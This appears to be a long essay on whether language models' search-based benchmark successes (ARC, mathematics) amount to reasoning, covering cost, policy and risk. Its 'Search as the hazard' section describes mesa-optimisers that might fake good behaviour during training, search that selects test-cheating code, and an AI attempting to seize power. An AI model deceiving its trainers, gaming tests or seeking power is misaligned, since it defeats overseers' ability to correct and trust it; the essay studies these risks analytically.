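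Roitblat also predicted that current models could repeat known solutions to "insight problems" but could not solve ones to which nobody knew the answer. Insight problems, such as the chessboard with two missing corners, become easy once someone sees them in the right way. Another example, from Aaronson, is showing that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. Given this as a formula, a standard logic-solving program tries one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, while a person sees the reason at once. Roitblat's prediction has since been tested.

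That prediction now looks wrong. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories strongly criticised how AI companies pursue mathematics, but accepted that language models can solve major open problems in many of its fields. Arguing that the models solved the problems by trying things, and so needed no insight, would make "insight problem" mean only a problem that no search has solved yet. Roitblat's point about debt holds up better, since people had chosen those problems and stated them precisely.

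### Tao's "artificial general cleverness"

In a post from December 2025, Terence Tao had already proposed a name for this sort of success, "artificial general cleverness". He used the term for the ability to solve many kinds of hard problem by more or less ad hoc means. Tao doubted that current tools could reach genuine general intelligence, but thought that this cleverness was becoming a reality. The means may involve chance or brute force, may be unreliable, and may derive from similar tricks in the training data, but they can still work on a growing range of tasks, especially when strict checks filter out the failures. Tao compared the effect to a magic trick, which is less amazing once you know how the magician did it.

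This describes well how it feels to look inside such a system, but it is hard to use as a test. Tao says the means may be either impossible to interpret or traceable to known tricks, and much of human mathematics would also fit one of these descriptions. If a method counts as mere cleverness both when we can't see how it works and when we can, it isn't clear what would count as intelligence.

Tao's estimate of what the tools can do has risen sharply since then. In March 2026, Tao and Patel discussed how AI makes papers "richer and broader, but not deeper". By September, Tao had signed the declaration about major open problems. FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reports that Tao, in a November talk, called mathematics "almost the easiest task for AI to do".

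Tao still distinguishes solving a problem from understanding it, though his focus has shifted. He told the Harvard audience that the way AI solves problems "does not produce human understanding". This complaint is about what mathematicians learn from a proof, and it would apply even if the machine understood the proof perfectly. In *Meet the 'Mozart of maths'* (Green, 2026), Tao worries more generally that AI can give answers without any understanding of where they come from. He doesn't retract the idea of cleverness in any of these remarks, or defend the 2025 judgement about intelligence in detail.

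People who share this view of search can disagree about danger. Roitblat thinks that current models depend too much on people to pose the catastrophic risks that worry governments, and he expects harm to come from machine stupidity and human credulity. Tao told Green that breaking into a secure server is quite similar to solving a difficult mathematical problem, and that there is a serious risk of a major internet or banking outage within a year or so.

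### Moving the goalposts

Critics often say that sceptics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described sceptics who greeted every success in AI, from checkers onwards, with "that's not thinking". Chollet replies that these sceptics were right, though they may not have said why. The general intelligence behind a chess program is that of the researchers who created it, and the program is its product. If intelligence lies in acquiring skills, no single task can demonstrate it unless the task is itself to acquire many unfamiliar skills.

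This is a fair answer from someone who wrote the criterion down in advance, as Chollet did. In 2019 Chollet also suggested that a human-level ARC solver would mean people could teach an AI, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-level reasoning. But Chollet called this claim highly speculative, warned that ARC might have shortcuts, and planned to add new tasks. Harder versions of the test are therefore consistent with the original position. The later emphasis on compute is a bigger change, because the original formula did not include it. One can defend the change because the number of possibilities to search can grow explosively, but a system that did well by the 2019 definition might do badly by the new one.

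Roitblat answers more bluntly that moving the goalposts tacitly recognizes that solving a problem doesn't imply general intelligence. But unless sceptics also say what would count as success, this answer would let them move the goalposts indefinitely, and no result could prove them wrong.

### Is there one thing to measure?

A different challenge comes from philosophers who doubt that general intelligence is a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. This capacity is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are vastly many of both and no neutral way to weigh them against each other, so any overall score depends on someone's choice of weights.

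Suppose one system scores 9 on proofs and 1 on everyday visual scenes, while another scores 4 on each. With equal weights, the first system has the higher average, 5 to 4. If scenes count double, the second does, 4 to about 3.7. Rankings under Chollet's full formula can also depend on the weights, which Chollet calls subjective.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which does some things far better than people and makes mistakes that hardly any person would make. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Critics have taken these mistakes to show that the classifiers never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent result on one kind of test doesn't prove broad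 ability.

This weakens a common argument against search, that people consider a handful of ideas where a machine needs thousands. The comparison shows that the machine works in an unfamiliar way, but not, by itself, that it can do fewer kinds of things, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition sets no limit on the number of tries. But their argument doesn't settle the question of transfer. Even if no scale ranks all minds, we can still test whether a system that solved one set of problems by search can solve another.

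### What would count against the view

Another record on a familiar benchmark would change few minds, since holders of this view have already explained why they discount such results. Chollet suggests a more telling test, in which the solver could ask for as many new inputs to the same puzzle as it liked and would get feedback on each answer until it was reliably right. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed. Suppose a system started with no more relevant knowledge than people have and needed no more feedback than they do, on many kinds of puzzle that neither it nor its developers had seen. Anyone who accepts the 2019 definition would then have to call it intelligent, however many candidates it discarded along the way.

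For those who think computation matters too, the obvious thing to measure is how much more of it a system needs as problems grow. One could give the system an unfamiliar puzzle like the cut chessboard, first in a version small enough to solve by trying arrangements, then in one far too large for that. If it answered the large version quickly, with a reason that held for every size, it would have learned something general from the small one. If the computation it needed grew out of reach, the sceptics would have been right about that system.

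In Roitblat's version, the system gets a vague problem of a kind its developers have not prepared it for. It must decide how to represent the problem and what would count as solving it, which people now do for it, and produce an answer that experts judge useful. Someone who would reject all of these results because a look-up table could in principle have produced the same behaviour is making Block's point about what intelligence means. That point may be correct, but it gives us no way to predict what the system will do next.

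## The view that well-guided search is reasoning

People who take the opposite view agree that trying every possibility is not reasoning, but they deny that a language model does this when it writes 8,000 programs for a puzzle. They think people also solve problems by search, and that intelligence is largely knowing where to look.

### Generating and testing

Newell and Simon proposed the heuristic search hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). A heuristic is a rule of thumb about which possible solutions look promising. According to the hypothesis, an intelligent system solves a problem by generating possible solutions and modifying them until one passes a test.

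They offered this as an answer to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how people can look for something when they don't know what it is, and how they would know if they found it. They replied that someone with a problem has a test for the solution but can't immediately produce anything that passes it. For example, a chess player can recognise checkmate without knowing how to force it.

Their simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. One way to solve it is to try numbers for X until the two sides match, which nobody would call intelligent. A better generator subtracts CX from both sides, then subtracts B, then divides by A − C. It still produces one expression after another and compares each with the form of the answer, but it never makes a wrong move. Both procedures are searches, but the second uses the rules of algebra to skip nearly all the candidates.

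In chess, nobody can skip that much. If a player considers 30 moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 810,000 positions. With three moves at each turn, it means examining 81. Newell and Simon drew roughly this contrast between chess programs, some of which examined a million branches, and grandmasters, who seldom explored more than a hundred. They explored fewer branches mostly because they considered fewer moves at each turn. Looking fewer turns ahead made much less difference. Grandmasters could consider so few moves because they recognised about 50,000 patterns on the board, many of which suggested what to do.

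So we should judge a system's intelligence by how many candidates it would have needed to try if it had known less, not by how many it tried. They suggested that even the insight about colours in the cut chessboard may come from a search through different ways of representing the problem. But no system can do better than chance if the solutions are scattered at random among the candidates. "General" intelligence can therefore only mean an ability to find and use whatever pattern a problem has.

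### Sutton's history of brute force

Newell and Simon thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive search. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton recalls that researchers who had tried to build human knowledge of chess into their programs took this badly, saying that brute force was not a general strategy and that people didn't play that way. Much the same happened in Go twenty years later. In each case, human knowledge helped at first, but methods that could use more computation eventually did better. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

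This history is a good answer to the complaint that a method can't be intelligent because people don't use it. It is weaker evidence about general reasoning, since Deep Blue used a general method but could only play chess.

Sutton is also hard to cite in defense of language models. He wants systems that can discover things as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a language model learns from a huge collection of what people have discovered. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models are a dead end.

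### Intelligence as efficient optimisation

A third version of the view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, whose *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) uses its title as a definition of intelligence. Optimisation here means steering events towards preferred outcomes, and "cross-domain" means doing so in many kinds of situation. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

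Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) describes a way to measure this in bits. The score is the number of times you have to halve 1 to reach the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes, which is worth 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good. Achieving an outcome in the top millionth is worth about 20 bits.

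Yudkowsky divides the bits by the resources used. Without that step, as a commenter pointed out, exhaustive search would usually score highest. Evolution works across domains, having produced both the bee and the beaver, but it needed millions of real experiments, and he calls it "unbelievably stupid" by human standards. A system that writes 8,000 programs where a person would consider a handful also loses marks under this definition.

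Dividing by resources also causes a problem. Another commenter imagined a supercomputer that thinks at the level of a third-grader and a phone that thinks at the level of a second-grader with a thousandth of the resources. The division makes the phone far more intelligent, which is not how anyone uses the word. The economist Robin Hanson objected that a system has many inputs, and that it makes more sense to ask how its output changes as each one increases. That seems right to me as a matter of measurement, but his objection doesn't apply to the bits themselves, which are the useful part for judging a search.

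### How much the search supplies

Suppose that the right program for a puzzle is 100 tokens long, and that a blind generator would pick each token from 50 equally likely ones. There are 50^100 such programs, so hitting one particular program by chance takes

100 × log₂ 50 ≈ 564 bits

Picking one program out of 8,000 supplies at most log₂ 8,000, or about 13 bits. The generator has to supply the other 551.

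More tries hardly change this, because each doubling adds only one bit. A million tries supply 20 bits and a billion supply 30. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked Greenblatt whether a random code generator would count as intelligent, since it too would eventually hit a correct solution. In this example, the generator would need to produce about 10^170 programs to do so.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) makes the same point in general terms. With blind sampling, the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the length of the program. If a language model proposes a good program with probability p, it needs roughly 1/p tries, whatever the length. The bottleneck is therefore the quality of the proposals, not the checking.

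The arithmetic applies to people as well. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky notes that singling out one of 100 million hypotheses takes about 27 bits of evidence. When Einstein first thought of the equations of general relativity, he must already have had enough evidence to pick them out, even if they felt like a hunch. Hanson replied that Einstein might have been lucky, since most theorists who think they are right are wrong. In that case physics as a whole was doing the search, with theorists generating hypotheses and experiments checking them. But 4,000 rival theorists would account for only 12 bits.

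The generator's share is easy to overlook. One reason, according to *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), is that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee would find hard. Programmers barely count writing code that runs as an achievement, so they notice the 8,000 attempts more than the generator's 551 bits.

Experiments with program-writing systems show the same division of labour. *Narcissus* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model's suggestions to decide where to search. On one text-processing task, blind enumeration reached its limit of a million programs having tried only tiny ones. The new system concentrated on programs about as long as the 41 usable ones that GPT-4o had suggested, and solved the task. Search still added a great deal. Across all the tasks, a cheap model solved 20% directly and 47% when its suggestions were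 combined with search, compared with 31% for GPT-4o directly.

The sophistication of the search method may matter less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) examines elaborate systems that use a language model to mutate and recombine programs over many generations. In four domains, with equal budgets, either plain repeated sampling or a simple sequential version of it did at least as well as a purpose-built system.

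### What the other 551 bits might be

The calculation shows that most of the information came from somewhere other than selection, but this doesn't mean the model reasoned, because the information could have come from several other places.

The true number is smaller than 551 bits, because many programs may be correct. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that two different pieces of code can compute the same function. If renaming variables and rearranging lines gave 10^30 versions of the right program, finding one of them would take 100 fewer bits. But the generator's share would disappear only if one in every 8,000 random strings of tokens were a correct program.

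Much of what remains is knowledge of Python, which has nothing to do with the puzzle. Suppose that someone who knew Python and the general style of ARC, but hadn't seen this puzzle, would find four tokens plausible at each point instead of 50. Finding the program would then take 200 bits. Selection would still supply 13 of them, so the other 187 would have to come from reading the worked examples. The figure of four is invented. But only the bits that come from the examples could reflect reasoning about the puzzle, and there may be far fewer of them than the figure based on 50 tokens suggests.

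People supply some of the bits too. Greenblatt's better prompts and revision step cut the number of tries needed by a factor of nearly 200. That is worth between 7 and 8 bits, more than half as many as the search supplied. The choice of programming language can supply far more. If a special-purpose language has 100 operations and a rule chains four of them together, there are only 100 million possible programs. Specifying one takes 27 bits, compared with 564 in Python, and the people who chose the operations supplied the difference.

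Finally, a model that had memorised the solution would supply all 564 bits on its first try. Block's conversation machine works this way. GPT-4o's similar scores on published and unpublished puzzles make memorisation unlikely for ARC, but that evidence is not part of the calculation.

### Does a difference of degree matter?

When Greenblatt said that people and GPT-4o differ in degree, the obvious reply was that thousands of tries is a very large degree. In bits the gap looks small. Someone who considers eight ideas gets 3 bits from selection, while GPT-4o gets 13 from its 8,000 programs. If the target takes hundreds of bits, both get nearly all of them in some other way. The human count may also be too low, since Greenblatt claimed only that people *consciously* consider fewer candidates. (Networks may likewise look ahead internally before they write anything.)

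Another reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that people dislike mass sampling only because their brains can't do it, and that it would be foolish not to use it on a machine that can run thousands of attempts in parallel. *Brute intelligence* (2026), an essay on AI's recent successes in mathematics, asks how being smarter differs from being fast enough.

Longer problems can widen the gap between good and poor generators. Suppose a task has five steps, each as hard as one ARC puzzle, and nothing can be checked until the end. A generator that needs eight tries per step faces about 33,000 combinations, which a computer could get through. A generator that needs 8,000 tries per step faces about 3 × 10^19, which is far too many to search. But if each step can be checked as it is finished, the second generator needs only about 40,000 tries in total. The gap of ten bits per step between the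 two generators is therefore decisive only when partial results can't be tested.

### Which costs to count

Both sides in this dispute care about efficiency, but they measure it differently. Imagine that a grandmaster finds a winning move after looking at 80 positions, and a gifted beginner finds the same move after looking at 5,000. Newell and Simon would see more intelligence in the grandmaster's play, because stored patterns let a player avoid search. Chollet's formula could favour the beginner, who needed far less experience, because it doesn't count the computation used to examine the extra positions.

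Like the grandmaster, a language model guesses well because of what it has learned, in its case from more text than anyone could read. Those who think well-guided search is reasoning mostly see no problem with this, since people also rely on what they have learned. The sceptics reply that learned patterns stop helping when a problem is unfamiliar enough.

Some writers fit neither side neatly. Sutton welcomes any amount of computation but objects to building in human discoveries, which puts him close to the sceptics on knowledge. Yudkowsky prefers to divide by resources, including computing power. As an alternative, he suggests measuring how much earlier optimisation a system needed to get its result. A model's training would presumably count against it on that measure.

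### What would count against this view

The view would be hard to defend if language models guided searches no better than much simpler generators do. This can happen. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) reports a search for formulas that approximate the equations of physics while preserving some of their exact properties. With full feedback from the checker, 55% of the model's proposals passed, against 50% for a method based on a human expert's knowledge. Two versions that gave the model less information about earlier attempts did not significantly beat random search. The guidance in this search seems to have come largely from the checker's reports. A defender could say that using such reports well is itself reasoning, but would have to give up the idea that the model could guide the search well from the start.

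A more direct test for ARC would be to show the model the worked examples from a different puzzle, collect 8,000 programs, and run them against the original puzzle's examples. If as many passed as when the model saw the right examples, it would have been listing common grid operations without using the puzzle, and selection would have found the rule. If almost none passed, the model must have been getting information about the rule from the examples before any program ran.

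Yudkowsky's definition also requires that the guidance still work in a new domain. One could test this by inventing a programming language with unfamiliar rules, explaining it in the prompt, and counting how many more tries the model needs than in Python. A modest increase would fit the view. If the model needed nearly as many tries as blind search, its good guesses in Python would have depended on having seen so much Python.

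## The view that danger depends on results and cost, not on understanding

On a third view, we should judge how dangerous a system is by what it can do and at what cost, whatever we think reasoning is. If a model failed the last test described above because its good guesses depended on having seen so much Python, it would still write working Python, and anyone worried about malware would have little reason to feel relieved. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, a 2024 interview with Mike Knoop, the host Nathan Labenz imagined a language model combined with search modules. Some people would object that it was still brute-forcing the answer, but Labenz thought this wouldn't matter much in practice if the system was fast and cheap enough to compete with people.

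### Expensive success as a warning

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt argues for giving tests plenty of compute because prices fall. If a system can do a task only at ten times the cost of human labour, nobody will use it for ordinary work, and it will fail a test with a tight budget. But developers find savings and computing gets cheaper. If the task costs $100 in wages and $1,000 in computing, and the price of computing halves every year, the machine will be cheaper than the person within four years. An expensive success gives early warning of this, which a test that forbids expensive methods would miss.

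Greenblatt had already identified two ways to reduce the cost. Stopping early on puzzles that the programs consistently solved might have saved 25% to 35%. Requesting more replies at once, so that each long prompt was sent less often, would have roughly halved the cost. Together, these changes would have cut the bill to about a third of the original.

Prices since then support Greenblatt's view, at least for ARC. OpenAI charged $15 per million output tokens for GPT-4o in June 2024, so the 4.8 million tokens used per puzzle cost $72, and Greenblatt estimated that the prompts cost about the same. Moghe and Chin's harness solved 67% of the public test puzzles in 2026 for $0.62 each. The price per puzzle fell by a factor of more than 200 in about two years, while the score rose. Some of that fall may be specific to ARC, because developers have had years to prepare for its public puzzles.

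Knoop expected something similar, although he disagreed with Greenblatt about what a fair test should allow. He told Labenz that without a demand for efficiency, general intelligence would be mere brute-force search, which is why the contest limits compute. Yet he also expected that scores from the leaderboard allowing expensive methods would "roll down" to the one requiring cheap methods. Once someone shows that something is possible, others work hard to do it more cheaply, much as more runners broke the four-minute mile after the first one did.

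But falling prices only help with tasks that the method can already do. Greenblatt's score rose by about 3 points with each doubling of the number of programs, so if the price fell tenfold, the same money would buy roughly 10 more points. Cheaper attempts won't help if a model has practically no chance of producing a right answer. Success on puzzles may also give little warning of other abilities. Greenblatt thought that gains on ARC might not carry over to more important tasks, and preferred tests in which AI does the work of scientists and engineers.

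Human wages can also be the wrong comparison. A criminal group that can't find a skilled attacker willing to work for it might gladly pay ten times the normal wage to have a machine do the job. In that case the expensive success is already dangerous, so it comes too late to serve as a warning.

### The bet on a plateau

Greenblatt was mainly worried about AI that could massively accelerate research and development. It seemed plausible to Greenblatt that language models could do this with between 100 and 10 billion times more effective training compute and suitable tools and harnesses. Greenblatt replied that people who rely on Chollet and Knoop's forecast of a plateau may dramatically underestimate the danger if the forecast is wrong.

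The post's example was Knoop's opposition to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises an early version, which required developers of powerful models, and companies providing the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against "critical harms". Greenblatt thought even a correct forecast of a plateau would be a poor reason to oppose the bill. Greenblatt described it as applying only to companies that spent at least $100 million on a training run. They had to test the model for dangerous capabilities, which is very cheap compared with training it, and add safeguards if the tests showed it could cause a catastrophe. If language models had stalled, the tests would have found nothing and the companies would have lost little.

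Knoop's public reasons were different. He signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, on the grounds that it would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses. The letter doesn't mention a plateau, so the link between Knoop's forecast and his politics rests on Greenblatt's word. (Another signatory did argue that way, calling AI "overblown marketing" and real artificial intelligence unlikely in the next 100 years.)

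Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* answered the complaint about small businesses by pointing to the $100 million threshold, which was meant to leave start-ups free to innovate. But several signatories ran companies that built on larger developers' openly released models, and the threshold didn't address their fear that those developers would stop releasing them.

After Newsom vetoed the bill, he convened a working group to design a new policy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). While considering the successor bill, the committee quoted a dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, in which measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Greenblatt's argument partly resolves this dilemma, because testing is a cheap way to get that evidence.

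Someone who cares about results and cost might still have objected to the threshold because it counted money spent on training, while a system's results also depend on money spent on search afterwards. A model that was cheaper to train could, with a large enough search budget, do things that a more expensive model couldn't do in one try.

### Would a catastrophe require generality?

JWS, the forum commenter who thought that Greenblatt's harness had been the hard part, thinks generality is central to whether AI is a catastrophic risk. JWS's argument builds on what Chollet told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. Chollet said that memorisation can automate almost anything as long as the situation doesn't change, and that this might cover many jobs. He compared life to a strategy game in which fog hides part of the map, and other parts have changed since the player last saw them. A player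 could memorise every route if the map were complete and permanent, but otherwise needs intelligence to find a way through. He said a self-driving car trained around San Francisco would fail in London.

JWS extends this argument to catastrophic risk. If language models can't cope with novelty, JWS expects them to disrupt the economy but doubts that they could perform the novel acts needed to threaten humanity. The argument is serious because an AI that tried to seize power would face people who changed their defences as soon as they noticed. It would have no worked examples to check its plans against, and it couldn't make thousands of failed attempts before one succeeded.

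A harmful act doesn't have to be new. One commenter under Greenblatt's post agreed with Chollet that language models rely on shallow rules of thumb and memorised information, but thought this might not stop them from "being dangerous in various ways". JWS partly concedes the point. Greenblatt remarked that one can build a system around people that leaves them nothing interesting to do. JWS agreed, and called this perhaps their greatest fear about giving power to complex AI systems. A combination of parts might replace people even if none of the parts was intelligent.

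The forecast behind the argument has also fared badly. Chollet said in the interview that existing technology had reached a plateau. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored so well on ARC that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) predicted that o3 would compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". ARC Prize also wrote that more compute could not have got such results from GPT-4, and credited a new architecture. So Chollet was right that scale alone wasn't enough, but progress did not stop. ARC Prize (2025) still held that general AI would need new ideas, but whether the next advance comes from a new idea or from more compute matters little to how dangerous it is.

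The Navier–Stokes proof was new, so search can produce new results when there is a way to check them. JWS would have to make the narrower argument that a catastrophe requires something new that cannot be checked in advance.

Even if that is true, it isn't very reassuring, because somebody may build the general system that JWS thinks is missing. Labenz imagined a new kind of program that could solve an ARC puzzle for one cent, and guessed that it would be too small to hold the understanding of human values that large language models have. If it pursued open-ended goals, it might not stop when it should. By this reasoning, the efficient problem-solver that Chollet hopes for could be more dangerous than one that needs thousands of tries.

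### Search as the hazard

Before large language models, much of the worry about AI concerned systems of the kind Labenz imagined, which are good at finding ways to reach a goal and indifferent to everything else. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, locate the danger in search itself. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Good results alone don't make a system an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

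Training is also a search, since it adjusts a network's weights to improve a score. It might sometimes produce a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Developers choose the score used in training, but the network's own objective is whichever one happened to do well on that score.

They give the example of an agent trained to reach the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. The agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and other objects that are red. If it learned to reach something red, it will go to those objects instead of the door.

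Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour internal search. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation and has to prepare a network for N situations that each need a different response. Building a network that can supply x bits of search by itself uses up f(x) of the P bits. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building an internal search network that supplies 20 bits in each situation uses 300 of them. With 10 situations, training gives each one 100 bits without search. With search, each gets 70 + 20 = 90, so the search isn't worth building. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without search and 7 + 20 = 27 with it.

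Hubinger and colleagues admit that this toy model makes questionable simplifications. Still, it suggests that internal search helps in the most varied situations, which is also where Chollet thinks memorisation fails. A system that overcame Chollet's objection by learning to search would therefore be the kind that worries Hubinger and colleagues.

They worry because the ability to search can carry over to new surroundings when the intended goal doesn't. An agent with a few fixed habits might wander harmlessly among blue doors, but an agent that plans would reach the red objects in every maze. A stronger search also considers more plans, including extreme ones that nobody thought to rule out. A capable enough system might even work out that it is in training and behave well for now because that serves its own objective later.

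None of this follows from drawing many samples. Generating and discarding programs didn't change GPT-4o's weights, so it couldn't have given the network an objective. The script that discarded the programs did have an objective, to match the worked examples, so the script and GPT-4o together arguably count as an optimiser. But Greenblatt wrote that objective, anyone can read it, and it no longer applies once the puzzle is finished.

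An objective may be wrong even if everyone can read it. Suppose a programmer wants working software and searches for code that passes a set of tests. One attempt in 5,000 cheats the tests, and one in 20,000 works. A single attempt will almost certainly do neither, but if the programmer keeps searching until an attempt passes, that attempt will be a cheat four times out of five.

The point about sampling is also weaker for systems that do more than sample. If developers train a model on the answers that passed, the selection changes the network. Hubinger and colleagues expect internal search to be more likely in systems that can store intermediate results and return to them, because a system with little time to compute each output does better with ready-made rules of thumb. They were thinking of recurrent networks, which pass information from one step to the next, but a reasoning model can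 do the same with its chain of text.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) expressed certainty that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and said it would be hard to tell whether a given network contained one. It also left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. If search isn't necessary, a network could pursue a bad goal without it. A network might also search without having a coherent objective, looking for one thing today and something unrelated tomorrow, which would be much less alarming.

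### Facts that would separate the claims

Greenblatt's warning depends on what happens to prices outside ARC. To test it, one could take dangerous or economically important tasks that AI systems first managed at great expense, leave out any that developers had specially prepared for, and check what the same result costs a few years later. If it usually still cost much more than paying a person to do the task, expensive success would be a poor warning.

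JWS's claim depends on what a catastrophe would involve. One could divide a possible route to catastrophe into steps and ask whether an AI could copy each step from a known case, rehearse it, or check it before acting. If an AI could do at least one of these for nearly every step, it could be catastrophically dangerous without being general. But if the decisive steps allowed none of them, we could learn little about the worst outcomes from falling prices for tasks with a good checker.

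Whether Hubinger and colleagues are right about a particular model depends on how it behaves when its surroundings change. It may lose its skill, or it may pursue the wrong goal as skillfully as before. Results and costs from training can't show which will happen, because as long as all the doors are red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same score at the same cost.

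## Whether a benchmark can tell search from understanding

Many benchmarks record only right answers, so a system that tried everything can score as well as one that worked out the rule. Chollet designed ARC in 2019 partly to expose systems that rely on shortcuts, and the ARC Prize Foundation has since released two harder versions. On the latest, the best score by a language model rose from under 1% to 100% in about eight months.

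### How search got through the first version

ARC-AGI-1 had two defences against shortcuts. Its puzzles all follow different rules, and each comes with too few examples for the statistical learning that had worked well on other tasks. But neither defence stops a program from trying one rule after another until something fits. The winner of the 2020 contest, which drew 913 teams, did this with combinations of hand-made grid operations and solved about 20% of the private puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this approach remained dominant for the next three years.

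Language models on their own did worse. ARC Prize reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% four years later. Throughout that period, the best results on a test of general intelligence came from programs that almost nobody would call intelligent.

A very different system later got about the same score as the 2020 winner. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers (large language models have billions). For each puzzle, it starts from random values and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, looking for the most compact description of it. It has no library of operations, yet it solves 20% of the public evaluation set. The two systems were tested on different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is approximate. Still, nobody could tell from the score alone which system had tried thousands of ready-made rules and which had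 worked out a rule from the examples.

### What o3 gained from 1,024 attempts

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles. It scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, costing about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, costing about $4,560 per puzzle. A person would have done a puzzle for about $5. o3 had no public price at the time, so its costs here are based on a later price for o3-pro, a related model.

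Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens at either setting, so the extra money went to more attempts. Going from six attempts to 1,024, about 7.4 doublings, added 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt's GPT-4o system had gained about 3 points per doubling, though it had more room to improve. Six attempts were enough for most of o3's success, so repeated sampling can't be the main explanation.

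Chollet thought the important search happened within each attempt. He still held that an ordinary language model can only reapply programs it has memorised, but he guessed that o3 could combine them into new ones. It would do this by searching through possible chains of reasoning, which he regarded as programs written in English, while a second model presumably judged which looked promising. He called this a form of "deep learning-guided program search".

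This was speculation about a system whose workings he couldn't see. Still, he found no conflict between search and real ability. He wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never met, and that its scores weren't merely the result of brute force. He did have reservations about the kind of search. Nobody can run a program written in English on the worked examples to test it, so another model has to judge it, and that model may judge badly when the problem is unfamiliar. He also thought the system depended on human examples of reasoning.

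There were other reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Even with 1,024 attempts, o3 failed about 9% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set, including some that people find straightforward. And by then, a large combination of low-cost contest entries could solve 81% of the private set.

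### Longer rules, then lower prices

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, may require the solver to apply several rules in sequence, or to read shapes as symbols for what to do elsewhere in the grid. The foundation tested the puzzles on over 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved.

Longer rules are especially difficult for blind search. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10^8 possible programs of four operations and 10^16 of eight. Chollet expected o3's score to drop below 30% on the new puzzles, even with a lot of computing power.

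Search without any neural network still solves some of the puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that mutates and selects candidate rules, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. The third-placed entry in the 2025 contest scored a similar 12.64% on the private set. Adding the program to the 2025 winner, a neural system, raised the contest score from 24% to 31.53%. So the designers made blind search much less effective, but it still works on some puzzles.

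The more successful systems cost far more. The table gives prices from ARC Prize (2025) and its earlier test of o3. The last column is the price per puzzle attempted divided by the share of puzzles solved.

| System | Test | Score | Price per puzzle tried | Price per puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 1,024 attempts, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $5,200 |
| o3, 6 attempts, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | $26 | $34 |
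| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| 2025 contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |

A year after o3, Claude Opus 4.5 was solving harder puzzles for about a sixth of what o3's cheaper setting had cost per solution. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because Opus 4.5 solved only 37.6% of the puzzles, and those were presumably the easier ones.

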